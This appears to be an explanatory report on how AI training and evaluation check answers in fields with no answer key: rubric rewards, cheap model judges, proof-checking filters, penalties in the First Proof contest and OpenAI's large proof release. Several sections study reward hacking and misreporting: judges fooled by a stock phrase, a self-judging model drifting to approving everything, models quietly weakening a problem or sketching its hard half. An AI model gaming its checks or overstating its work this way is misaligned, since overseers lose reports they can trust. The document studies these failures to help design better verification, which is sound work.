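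Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and −5 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but recommends the drug without asking about allergies scores 5 of 15 possible points, or 0.33. The physicians write the rubric once, and a judge can then apply it to every answer the model gives in training.

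Splitting a judgment into parts also reduces random error. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, averaging over K criteria limits the variance to 1/(4K). With 12 criteria, the standard deviation is at most 0.14, compared with up to 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every criterion. Partial credit can also mislead, because an answer that meets two of three requirements earns two thirds of the reward even if the user needs all three.

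In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard set out to train a model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded only about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning, and had a model judge apply them.

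Training covered 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, which required 632,000 scores. If an expert needs ten minutes per rewrite and charges $100 an hour, the 100 expert grades cost about $1,670, or a quarter of a cent for each training score. Having experts grade every rewrite would cost about $10.5 million.

Searching with the original question put a passage containing the answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time. This fell to 68.0% with a model trained on a yes-or-no reward. A graded reward for the search results brought it back to 71.9%, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. Scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under the yes-or-no reward, compared with about 44% under the reward with the rubric.

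The evidence for finance is indirect, however. The questions came from Natural Questions, a general dataset, not from financial documents. The rubric supplied only 15% to 45% of the reward. The rest depended on whether the search results contained the known answer, so much of the checking still relied on an answer key.

### Cheap judges for medicine, law and finance

A rubric still needs a judge to apply it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared judges whose prices differed widely. They screened 52 judges and chose 12 to use in training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with expert rubrics.

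A HealthBench run of 100 steps needs 96,000 graded answers. The table gives the price of grading 1,000 answers and the corresponding price for a full run.

| Judge | 1,000 answers | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | $8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 read and wrote 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, so most of the cost difference comes from the price per token. The expensive judges also graded one criterion at a time, while the cheap ones graded up to three at once.

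After training, three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the results. The next table shows the average scores on the hard part of HealthBench. Agreement is how often a training judge gave the same verdict on a criterion as these three models.

| Training judge | Agreement | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
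| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B matched the best judge here, although it agreed with the leading models less often than GPT oss 20B did. Across the medical, legal and financial tests, the 8B model trained with Gemma scored an average of 0.010 below the one trained with the best judge in each comparison. Training with Gemma achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models.

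A simpler rule, choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, usually selected GPT oss 20B. The rule cut the cost by 99.7% and lost 0.027 on average, but on the full HealthBench test it lost 0.062 and achieved only 46% of the improvement. On that test, the two smaller models trained with GPT oss 20B finished slightly below their untrained scores. Plesner and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model with a weaker judge, LFM2 24B. By step 49, the trained model's answers had shrunk from about 800 tokens to about one.

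Using Qwen3 8B to judge its own answers cut its score from 0.16 to 0.08. Using it as the judge also lowered the scores of the two smaller models, so judging itself may not have been the cause. The researchers could not explain why it failed as a judge.

The study shows that some cheap judges can train a model well, but it doesn't show that expensive judges are a waste of money. The researchers didn't train a model with Claude Opus 4.6 or either of the other two final scorers as the judge, so a better judge might have produced a better model. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, and they didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions to measure the effect of chance.

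The final scores also depend on models rather than people. All three scorers agreed on 81.5% of criteria in one sample. Two human reviewers checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of passing such a test. All four authors list an affiliation with Handshake AI, which supplies AI training data, so they may have a commercial interest in how developers pay for training.

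### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Random errors affect all answers alike, so a model can't raise its reward by exploiting them. An exploitable error depends on something the model controls, such as length, tone or a stock phrase. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a particular harmless-looking sentence. Training makes accepted answers more probable, so a model that happens to use such a sentence will use it more often.

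Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept every wrong answer that contains a certain trick, and that 1% of the model's answers are of this kind. Before training, the judge is 99% accurate. Suppose also that training makes all accepted answers more common in the same proportion until they replace the rest.

| Question | Right before training | Trick before training | Right after training | Trick after training |
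|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

On the very hard question, the judge's accuracy falls from 99% to 9% even though the judge hasn't changed. The harm may also spread to other questions, because one trick can work on many of them, while each right answer has to be found separately.

Long training is effective at finding such weaknesses. If a trick appears in one answer in 10,000, a test of the judge on 300 answers will miss it 97% of the time, but a training run with 96,000 graded answers will contain about ten answers that use it. When the other seven answers in the group fail, the answer that uses the trick receives the largest possible advantage.

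Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments fit this account. The researchers replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model judge that predicted whether each program would pass. The judge's scores kept rising, while the true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. The judge recognised more than 90% of passing programs but also accepted too many failing ones. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the same model reached 87.1%. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers did not identify a particular trick behind the false passes.

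A model that judges its own work can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, because each update changes the judge as well. When Dash and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments, its accuracy on instructions with checkable requirements fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving almost everything. They address it by continuing to train the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too freely.

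Exploitation can be hard to recognise. In the legal and financial runs that Plesner and colleagues describe, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge graded them. The longer answers may have covered more of the rubric, or they may just have been more likely to pass. The researchers did not test which explanation was right.

Average accuracy can also hide a judge's faults even before training changes the answers. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that passes every answer is 90% accurate on it, but GRPO can't learn that criterion because every answer gets the same score. In the rubric experiments, agreement with the leading models accounted for about 65% of the differences between judges when the researchers left out the Qwen3 8B judge. When they included it and looked only at the 8B model's results, no measure of agreement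 accounted for more than about 10%.

A developer can therefore use a fixed test to screen out very weak judges, but needs fresh checks to find the faults that training exposes. These checks can be small. If a trick that fools the judge appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 100 recent answers has a more than 99% chance of including at least one example. Checking the sample would cost about $1,670 if an expert charged $100 an hour and spent ten minutes on each answer. The expert would still have to recognise that the answers using the trick were wrong.

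## Experiments: filtering answers before experts read them

A verifier that takes few resources to run can save expert time by checking every answer first and discarding those it judges wrong, so that the expert reads only the rest. Each wrong answer it accepts wastes one review, but a correct answer it rejects may be lost for good, because nobody reads the discarded answers. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the share of right answers a filter may lose, for example to 5%, and look for the filter that rejects the most wrong answers within that limit.

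### Reviews per right answer

Let s be the share of answers that are right, w the share of wrong answers the filter rejects, and b its false rejection rate. For each right answer that reaches them, experts have to read

1 + (1 − s)(1 − w)/(s(1 − b))

answers. The 1 is the right answer itself, and the fraction counts the wrong answers that get through with it.

The table applies the formula to results for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on First Proof problems. It assumes that 5% of answers are right and that each filter rejects 5% of the right ones. Voting means asking the model 16 times whether the whole proof is right and rejecting the proof if enough verdicts are negative. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $1,230 per review.

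| Filter | Wrong answers rejected | Reviews per right answer | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | $24,600 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 13.8 | $17,000 |
| Proposing and judging errors | 58.0% | 9.4 | $11,600 |
| The same, with a trained judge | 62.3% | 8.5 | $10,500 |

The saving depends on the assumption that 5% of answers are right. In the First Proof set, 35 of the 94 solutions are right, so experts would read 2.7 answers per right one without a filter and 1.7 with the third method. When right answers are rare, that method removes slightly more than half of the reading, and this share stays about the same as they become rarer. If AI systems produce ten times as many wrong answers, experts therefore still have nearly ten times as much work.

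A filter can still help when there is a queue. In the earlier example, a field receives 100 submissions a month, 22 of them right, and its experts can review only 20. The third method would pass about 54 submissions, including 21 of the 22 right ones. Experts reading 20 of these would confirm about eight results a month instead of four or five, although the backlog would still grow.

### Proposing an error, then judging it

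The method splits checking into two tasks. In the first, a model reads the proof and lists specific errors, with the location of each and the reason it might be fatal. It then divides the proof into two parts, divides each part again, and searches every part separately with the whole proof still available, for a total of up to seven searches.

In the second job, a model receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, minor or fatal (invalidating the proof). It does this 16 times for each error. The proof's score is the highest share of fatal verdicts for any one error, and the filter rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold.

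Judging a named error is easier because the judge doesn't have to find it. Someone who reads a whole proof and finds nothing wrong may have overlooked the bad step. But if the claim is that step 4 applies a theorem everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, as in one of the First Proof submissions, the judge just has to look up the theorem and read step 4. While training a model to check proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also found that confirming a reported error was easier than finding one, and that models needed fewer examples to learn to confirm errors.

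Nie and colleagues measured the difference with gpt-oss-120b. When judging whole First Proof solutions, the model rated a randomly chosen wrong one below a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time. It ranked a fatal error above a harmless one 90% of the time when judging proposed errors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they concern different items, and GPT-6 Astra rather than a mathematician decided which errors were fatal.

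The division of labour also lets the first model report doubtful errors freely, since the second can dismiss them. Asking for more verdicts on the whole proof doesn't have this benefit. Raising the number of verdicts from 16 to 64 left the rejection rate for wrong First Proof solutions at 35.6%.

### How well the filter works

The next table shows the share of wrong proofs the filter rejects when it may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. The Putnam is an American undergraduate competition, and Hard2Verify is a set of competition proofs written by AI models.

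| Proofs (wrong, right) | Model | Voting | Proposing and judging | With a trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (58, 50) | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify (163, 37) | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| First Proof (59, 35) | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| First Proof | GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

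Nie and colleagues chose weak models because they wanted to imitate research in which the verifier can't find the answer itself, and the latest models might solve these problems. A stronger model would probably reject more of these proofs, but it would also have to check proofs from stronger systems.

The trained judge learned from 1,687 proposed errors by group-relative training, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Training helped most on the Putnam problems, where the right proofs were official solutions and the wrong ones came from AI models, so some of the gain may come from recognising writing style. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the right and the wrong proofs, training did not improve the judge's results.

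The false rejection rates are also less certain than they look, because the researchers picked each threshold using the same proofs on which they report results. The sample is also small. With 35 correct proofs, a 5% limit allows the filter to reject only one, and a filter that really rejects 10% of correct proofs would stay within that limit about 12% of the time by chance.

A separate test fixed the threshold in advance, as a developer would in practice, using 100 other correct Putnam solutions and the same 5% target. The filter then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and two of 50 correct ones, while voting had to accept every proof. For research mathematics, someone would first have to collect enough correct proofs of the same kind.

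The computing cost is small. A Hard2Verify proof took about 187,000 tokens, or 19 cents at the price of $1 per million assumed earlier.

Nie and colleagues also tried the method with leading commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its area. The method found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. A referee would want to know about such mistakes, but a filter that rejected papers because of them would have discarded 11 good results. In another trial, the filter passed proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and other fields, and experts later confirmed the proofs.

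A checker can easily be too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one that did not pass a valid research proof in any of three runs, apparently because the proof left a convention unstated.

### Rewriting the proof so that its parts stand alone

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, all in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the conclusions of the blocks it relies on are true. The last step is to decide which of the reported errors matter. The structure resembles a Lean proof, but a language model checks it instead of Lean's kernel, so correctness is not guaranteed.

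In one example, a solution to an Olympiad problem proves that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. These two passages are far apart in the original text, but the rewritten version puts the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misuses it, which exposes the gap to the checker.

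They tested the method on research mathematics using 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had described 24 distinct errors. One run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the original proof. About three quarters of the errors that either method reported matched one the referees had described. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

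These results are weak evidence of how well the method works as a filter. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, too few to estimate how often it would reject a correct proof. Barkallah and colleagues also excluded borderline cases by keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed. Rewriting can also go wrong, as translation into Lean can, because a model may change the argument or fix its errors without flagging them. But the two approaches can be combined. When Nie and colleagues had a second model judge the errors found by block checking on Hard2Verify, the filter rejected 94.4% of wrong proofs at the 5% limit, up from 89.6% with voting.

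### A filter whose accepted proofs all held up

QED (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them. The researchers found that a model checking its own work in the same session tended to accept its own reasoning, so the checking agents see only the problem and the finished proof. The checking agents first compare the statement proved with the original word for word, because models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving a special case. They then look up every citation, and finally check the argument step by step. The writing agent must also mark the hardest original steps and give them in full detail. When the researchers removed this rule, the system worked out the easy half of a result and only sketched the hard half.

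In *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations*, An and Xu (2026) used QED to prove three results about how quickly a moving fluid can mix a substance. The system produced 66 candidate proofs and accepted 14, and the expert confirmed all 14. The work cost about $600 and took less than 36 hours of computing. An and colleagues report that, across 18 research projects, the verifier used GPT-5.5 to check 214 candidates and accepted 17, and experts confirmed all 17. The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added.

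This record is much better than that of ProofCouncil's critic, which accepted a First Proof solution that the referees rejected. But 14 proofs is a small sample. If 10% of the proofs QED accepts were wrong, all 14 would still be correct about 23% of the time. The expert was also an author of the paper and had posed the questions.

It is also unknown how many of the 52 rejected proofs were right. The limit on false rejections matters because a filter that accepts a single correct proof and rejects everything else gets the formula's perfect score of one review per right answer. Measuring false rejections by reading the rejected proofs would be slow, since only about one in 220 is right on the figures used for the third method above. Running the filter on proofs already known to be correct takes less work. False rejections do less harm in QED than in a journal's queue, because QED can try the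 same problem again.

### Deciding whether to submit

An AI system could run such a filter on its own answers and withhold any that fail. At 9.4 reviews per correct proof, a proof that passes still has only about an 11% chance of being correct. If a wrong proof only wastes the referee's time, the system should submit when a correct proof is worth more than the cost of 9.4 reviews, or about $11,600. Without the filter, a correct proof would have to be worth more than $24,600.

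Current scoring doesn't always reward AI systems for withholding answers. *RMA* (2026), which compares systems on First Proof's first batch, notes that Google DeepMind's Aletheia released no solution to four problems. Its overall comparison counts those four as failures, even though experts had nothing to read for them.

Letting a system resubmit rejected proofs weakens the filter. The third method lets through 42% of wrong proofs on a single try. If a system revises a wrong proof after each rejection and every new version has the same chance of passing, about 80% get through within three tries. Developers who allow resubmission therefore need a stricter threshold than these single-try tests suggest.

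### Using the filter as a reward

A developer could also use the filter's verdicts to train the system that writes the proofs, but the penalty would need to account for the filter's errors. With a perfect filter, a penalty of 1 would set a threshold of 50%. By the earlier formula for faulty verifiers, a filter that passes 42% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones lowers that threshold to about 15%. A penalty of about 2.2 would restore the 50% threshold, as long as training doesn't change the error rates.

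Shao and colleagues trained a proof writer on the verdicts of another model, the verifier. They first trained the verifier to match experts' scores for proofs, but it could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. They therefore added a model to check that the reported errors were real. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly rewards a verifier for finding the errors that experts marked.

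The proof writer also has to assess its own proof. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model admits its faults and nothing if the model calls it correct. If a proof is either right or wrong, the model earns more by calling it right whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The developer can use the self-assessment to decide which answers to withhold, but the 50% threshold stays the same however much a referee's time costs.

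The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam using heavy computation, and experts checked its best proofs. This is good evidence that a verifier's verdicts can be used to train a model to write proofs for competition problems. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels fully replaced expert labels. A proof counted as right if repeated checks found no genuine error, so a mistake that every check missed would have trained the verifier to accept similar mistakes. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

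### Wrong answers that experts miss

Training a model on a filter's verdicts favours any answer in which the filter finds no error, including wrong proofs whose errors are well hidden. Experts may miss these errors too. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that human raters, like model judges, become unreliable once a system has been trained hard enough to satisfy them.

Filtering can make confirmed results less reliable if the errors that get past the filter are also harder for experts to see. Suppose experts miss 5% of wrong proofs without a filter. For each right proof, they read 19 wrong ones and accept an average of 0.95, so nearly half of the results they confirm are false. With the third method, they read only 8.4 wrong proofs per right one and, at the same miss rate, accept 0.42. But if they miss 20% of the wrong proofs that pass the filter, they accept 1.7 per right one. Confirmed results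 become less reliable than they would be without a filter once the miss rate exceeds about 11%.

None of these studies measured whether experts miss a larger share of errors as a proof writer trains against a filter. A developer could test this by planting known errors in proofs from before and after training and asking referees to find them. Answer format may matter too. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in separate blocks from the start, which would make errors easier for both the filter and the expert to find.

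## Observation: what gets submitted when wrong answers are charged for, and when they are not

In the first two batches of First Proof, a system was not penalised for submitting a wrong proof. For the third batch, whose results First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October, the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one.

The rest of the test resembled the second batch. Five AI systems had 24 hours to prove ten unpublished research results without human help. Mathematicians already had proofs of all ten, none longer than 12 pages. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the attempts. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a double-blind review in which the experts gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work).

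### The charge and the break-even chance

The correctness score runs from −1 to 1. Two or three referees graded each submission, and First Proof counts it as correct if their scores average at least 0.5. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a blank submission scores 0, and so does a partial result that the system labels as partial.

If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the penalty is k = 1, so a system should submit a proof only when it is more than 50% sure the proof is right. When referees disagree, though, a system can gain by submitting a proof that First Proof doesn't count as correct. For example, if two referees give a proof 1 and a third gives it −1, it averages 0.33.

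If a wrong proof only wastes the referees' time, the earlier formula gives a penalty of 1 when reviewing a proof costs half of what it would be worth if right. Under the assumptions used for the second batch, the referees spent 480 hours on about 45 submissions, or nearly 11 hours per submission. At $100 an hour, each review cost about $1,070, so the penalty suits proofs worth about $2,100. It is too harsh for more valuable results and too lenient for minor ones, but First Proof used the same scale for all ten problems.

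An unsure system can also avoid the penalty by pointing out the gap in its proof, because acknowledged partial results score zero. The referees may learn something useful from such an answer, but they still have to read it, and the system isn't penalized for the time that takes.

### Which systems declined

*From Solvers to Research* gives the number of correct proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the same numbers and adds that Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. The table assumes that the other systems submitted something for every problem.

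| System | Models it uses | Correct | Submitted, not correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the second batch, which had no penalty for wrong answers, no system declined a problem. One submission was missing because, according to Schmitt and colleagues, repeated timeouts at OpenAI kept ProofCouncil from producing it. Declined problems rose from none out of 40 without the penalty to five out of 50 with it.

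All five came from one system, Siege, which did not take part in the second batch. Anthropic, which supplied Siege, may have built it to withhold doubtful proofs regardless of the scoring. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had withheld four solutions in the first batch, when there was no penalty to avoid. The penalty may have influenced Siege, but it evidently didn't make the other four systems decline.

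The referees read 22 unsuccessful proofs in each batch. Ten of the 22 in the third batch came from Humanize, the only entry to use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). First Proof reports that all of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, so Humanize would have scored higher on correctness by submitting nothing. The problems and the other systems also changed between batches, so the equal totals don't show what effect the penalty had.

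### Whether declining paid

The referees' average scores can lie anywhere on the scale. To show how the size of the penalty affects the ranking, the next table uses a simpler score: 1 point for each correct proof and minus k points for every other submission.

| System | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| MerLean | 4 | −2 | −14 | −50 |
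| Siege | 3 | 1 | −3 | −15 |
| Humanize | 0 | −10 | −30 | −90 |

With k = 1, Siege overtakes MerLean. MerLean solved one more problem but made four more unsuccessful submissions, so Siege ranks higher at any penalty above 0.25. The two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA changed places in the same way. With k = 3, only ProofCouncil scores higher than a system that submits nothing.

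Ten problems are too few to show that ProofCouncil's score would stay above zero at k = 3, which requires being right more than 75% of the time. A system that is right 70% of the time would solve at least nine of ten about 15% of the time. Siege's three correct proofs out of five are even weaker evidence, because a system that is right on only 40% of the problems it attempts would get at least three of five right about 32% of the time.

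With k = 1, declining the other five problems helped Siege's score only if it would have solved no more than two of them. If it had submitted proofs for all five, getting two right would have lowered its score by one point, and getting three right would have raised it by one.

ProofCouncil missed one problem in the whole set, so it solved at least four of the five that Siege declined, and GPT-6 Astra solved at least two. Both systems rely on OpenAI's models, so their results are only weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 would have done on those five. First Proof did not test Claude Opus 5.5 without Siege, so nobody knows how many it would have solved if it had submitted an answer to every problem.

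Siege gained nothing in the headline results. First Proof's announcement ranks systems by how many of the ten problems they solved, so a wrong proof counts the same as no proof. A developer who cares most about the headline should submit every attempt, even when the official score deducts points for wrong answers. The organisers could make the penalty matter by reporting the net score as prominently as the number of correct proofs.

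### The cost of a correct proof, including its review

GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce, or $3.60 each. Reviewing each one cost about $1,070 by the estimate above, roughly 300 times as much. For OpenAI's model in the second batch, the ratio was about 100. Reviews cost roughly the same in both batches, so the ratio rose because the answers became cheaper.

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. But once the referees' time is included, each of its correct proofs cost less:

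| System | Cost of running | Cost of review | Total per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $1,888 | $10,700 | $1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $36 | $10,700 | $1,530 |
| Humanize | about $2,000 | $10,700 | no correct proofs |

The difference between the first two is small and depends on the assumed hourly rate. If the referees' time cost only $50 an hour, GPT-6 Astra would come out ahead. The comparison still suggests that extra computing can be worth buying when it raises the share of proofs that pass. A developer who doesn't pay for the referees has less reason to buy it.

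Declining also saved the referees work. Reviewing Siege's five submissions cost about $5,300, or $1,780 for each correct proof. If it had submitted another five, all wrong, the cost per correct proof would have doubled to about $3,560.

Referees can't tell how good an answer is from how much the developer spent on it. ProofCouncil and Humanize each spent about $200 per problem, but ProofCouncil solved nine problems and Humanize solved none. Referees who read only expensive submissions would have read all of Humanize's wrong proofs and skipped GPT-6 Astra's seven correct ones.

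### Claims made without a charge

According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers of First Proof's first batch found that publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. If each right proof had earned 1 point and each wrong one had lost 1, the total would have been −6.

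OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, using models it was still developing. Its estimate of how many were probably right varied between five and six, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident about one attempt that experts judged incorrect. If exactly five had been right, the penalty for the other five would have cancelled the points for the correct proofs, and OpenAI would have scored the same as an entrant that submitted nothing. Readers at least knew which attempts OpenAI trusted most and could start with those.

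People also report their own systems' results outside the official test, where they choose how to count them. *Continual Graph Memory* presents Ansatz, a harness (software that directs a model through many steps), and reports ten passes out of ten on the second batch's problems. It discloses that one pass was for a partial result and counts nine full solutions. In First Proof's third batch, an acknowledged partial result would have earned nothing.

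Ansatz solved nine of the third batch's problems by its developers' count, the same number as ProofCouncil. No expert refereed Ansatz's proofs. A language model compared its recorded results with the published answers, which can show that a result matches the intended statement but doesn't check the proof. Ansatz also had more time than ProofCouncil, because its developers lifted the time limit on two problems it hadn't solved at first.

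The same study suggests why a penalty may not make a system decline. In one version of Ansatz, the agents that proposed a result also decided whether to accept it. They rejected only three of 831 results, most of them intermediate steps. An agent that accepts 99.6% of its own work will rarely abstain, however large the penalty. A fresh verifier later examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, but this doesn't give a reliable error rate because the researchers didn't choose the 206 at random and the verifier is itself a model.

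Penalizing wrong answers can also suppress useful ones. In *Suggestion: Make Evaluation Prompts More Flexible*, an entrant in a contest on the website AIcrowd complains that strict grading led everyone to answer "I don't know" frequently to keep their scores above zero. The entrant says the ten leading entries had stopped trying for partly correct answers, which human graders might have valued. This is one competitor's opinion, but it matches the results for the small models that Jha and colleagues trained, which gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. First Proof avoids part of the problem because a system can submit partial work without losing points, although it doesn't gain any either.

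### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's releases in 2026 had no referees or scoring rules, and they grew quickly. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* mentions one result from May, a solution to an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, including the disputed counterexample to Connes's conjecture. In September, it said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but didn't name them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained they couldn't verify claims without proofs.

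On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related papers. This answered the complaint about missing proofs but gave mathematicians far more to read. Specialists checking a single result can concentrate on one argument, but these papers covered most areas of mathematics, and each needed readers from its own field.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the company published results for about 9% of the problems. International Business Times says OpenAI chose the results it considered significant enough to publish. An outsider can't tell from this how many of the other attempts were wrong and how many were right but unimportant.

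The model may have had little encouragement to decline. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that most of the results came from a single prompt. He quotes a line from it saying that, even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution." International Business Times, citing Scientific American, says OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so it is unclear how widely this line applied. Such a prompt makes sense if the model attempts everything and the company then filters the answers to decide which ones other people have to read.

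Part of that filter was formal verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. That leaves roughly 216 families whose main results do not. If each of these results took as long to review as a First Proof submission, reviewing them all would take nearly five meetings of thirty experts. The real figure is probably higher, because First Proof chose problems with short known proofs and many families contain several manuscripts.

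### Corrections after one day

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof. Mowshowitz notes that they came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs. According to Techno-Science, the company also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. The repository records these changes.

The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because nobody could have read 722 research papers closely in a day. If mathematicians had examined only 72 of them and found every fault, 24% of those examined would be faulty. The share across the whole release could be lower than that if readers started with the papers that looked suspicious. Some of the revisions may also have been minor, like those the First Proof referees allowed in a passing proof.

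OpenAI acknowledges that some proofs were checked more than others and that those without a formal check may contain errors. It plans to add more formal proofs and to organise meetings where mathematicians can evaluate the work. These steps help, but they come after publication, so the first readers had to do much of the checking.

In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post on the release, Peter Woit of Columbia University says that some of the proofs are wrong and questions whether people can trust the Lean checks. The withdrawals support his first point. For the second, he cites doubts about the Navier–Stokes proof, where the known mismatches are a reason to doubt the paper rather than the theorem.

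### Objections that correct proofs don't answer

Most of Woit's criticism would stand even if every proof were right. He calls the release a "disorganized mess" and says he scrolled through long lists before realising they covered only a fraction of the papers. He thinks OpenAI could have tried far fewer problems and used the results to learn how to write more readable papers. In his view, mathematicians reward solving open problems as a proxy for gaining understanding, and OpenAI took advantage of this by solving as many as it could.

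OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians formed in September, and says it drew on the group's advice when deciding how to release the results. Woit points out that AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The group has not endorsed the findings, and it left the mathematical community to judge how far OpenAI followed its recommendations.

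Other mathematicians were enthusiastic. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, describes a profession divided between excitement and alarm about what AI will do to peer review and graduate study. Much of the excitement was about a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a claim about where a function important in the study of prime numbers can equal zero. OpenAI's result rules out zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis would rule them out above 1/2. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal."

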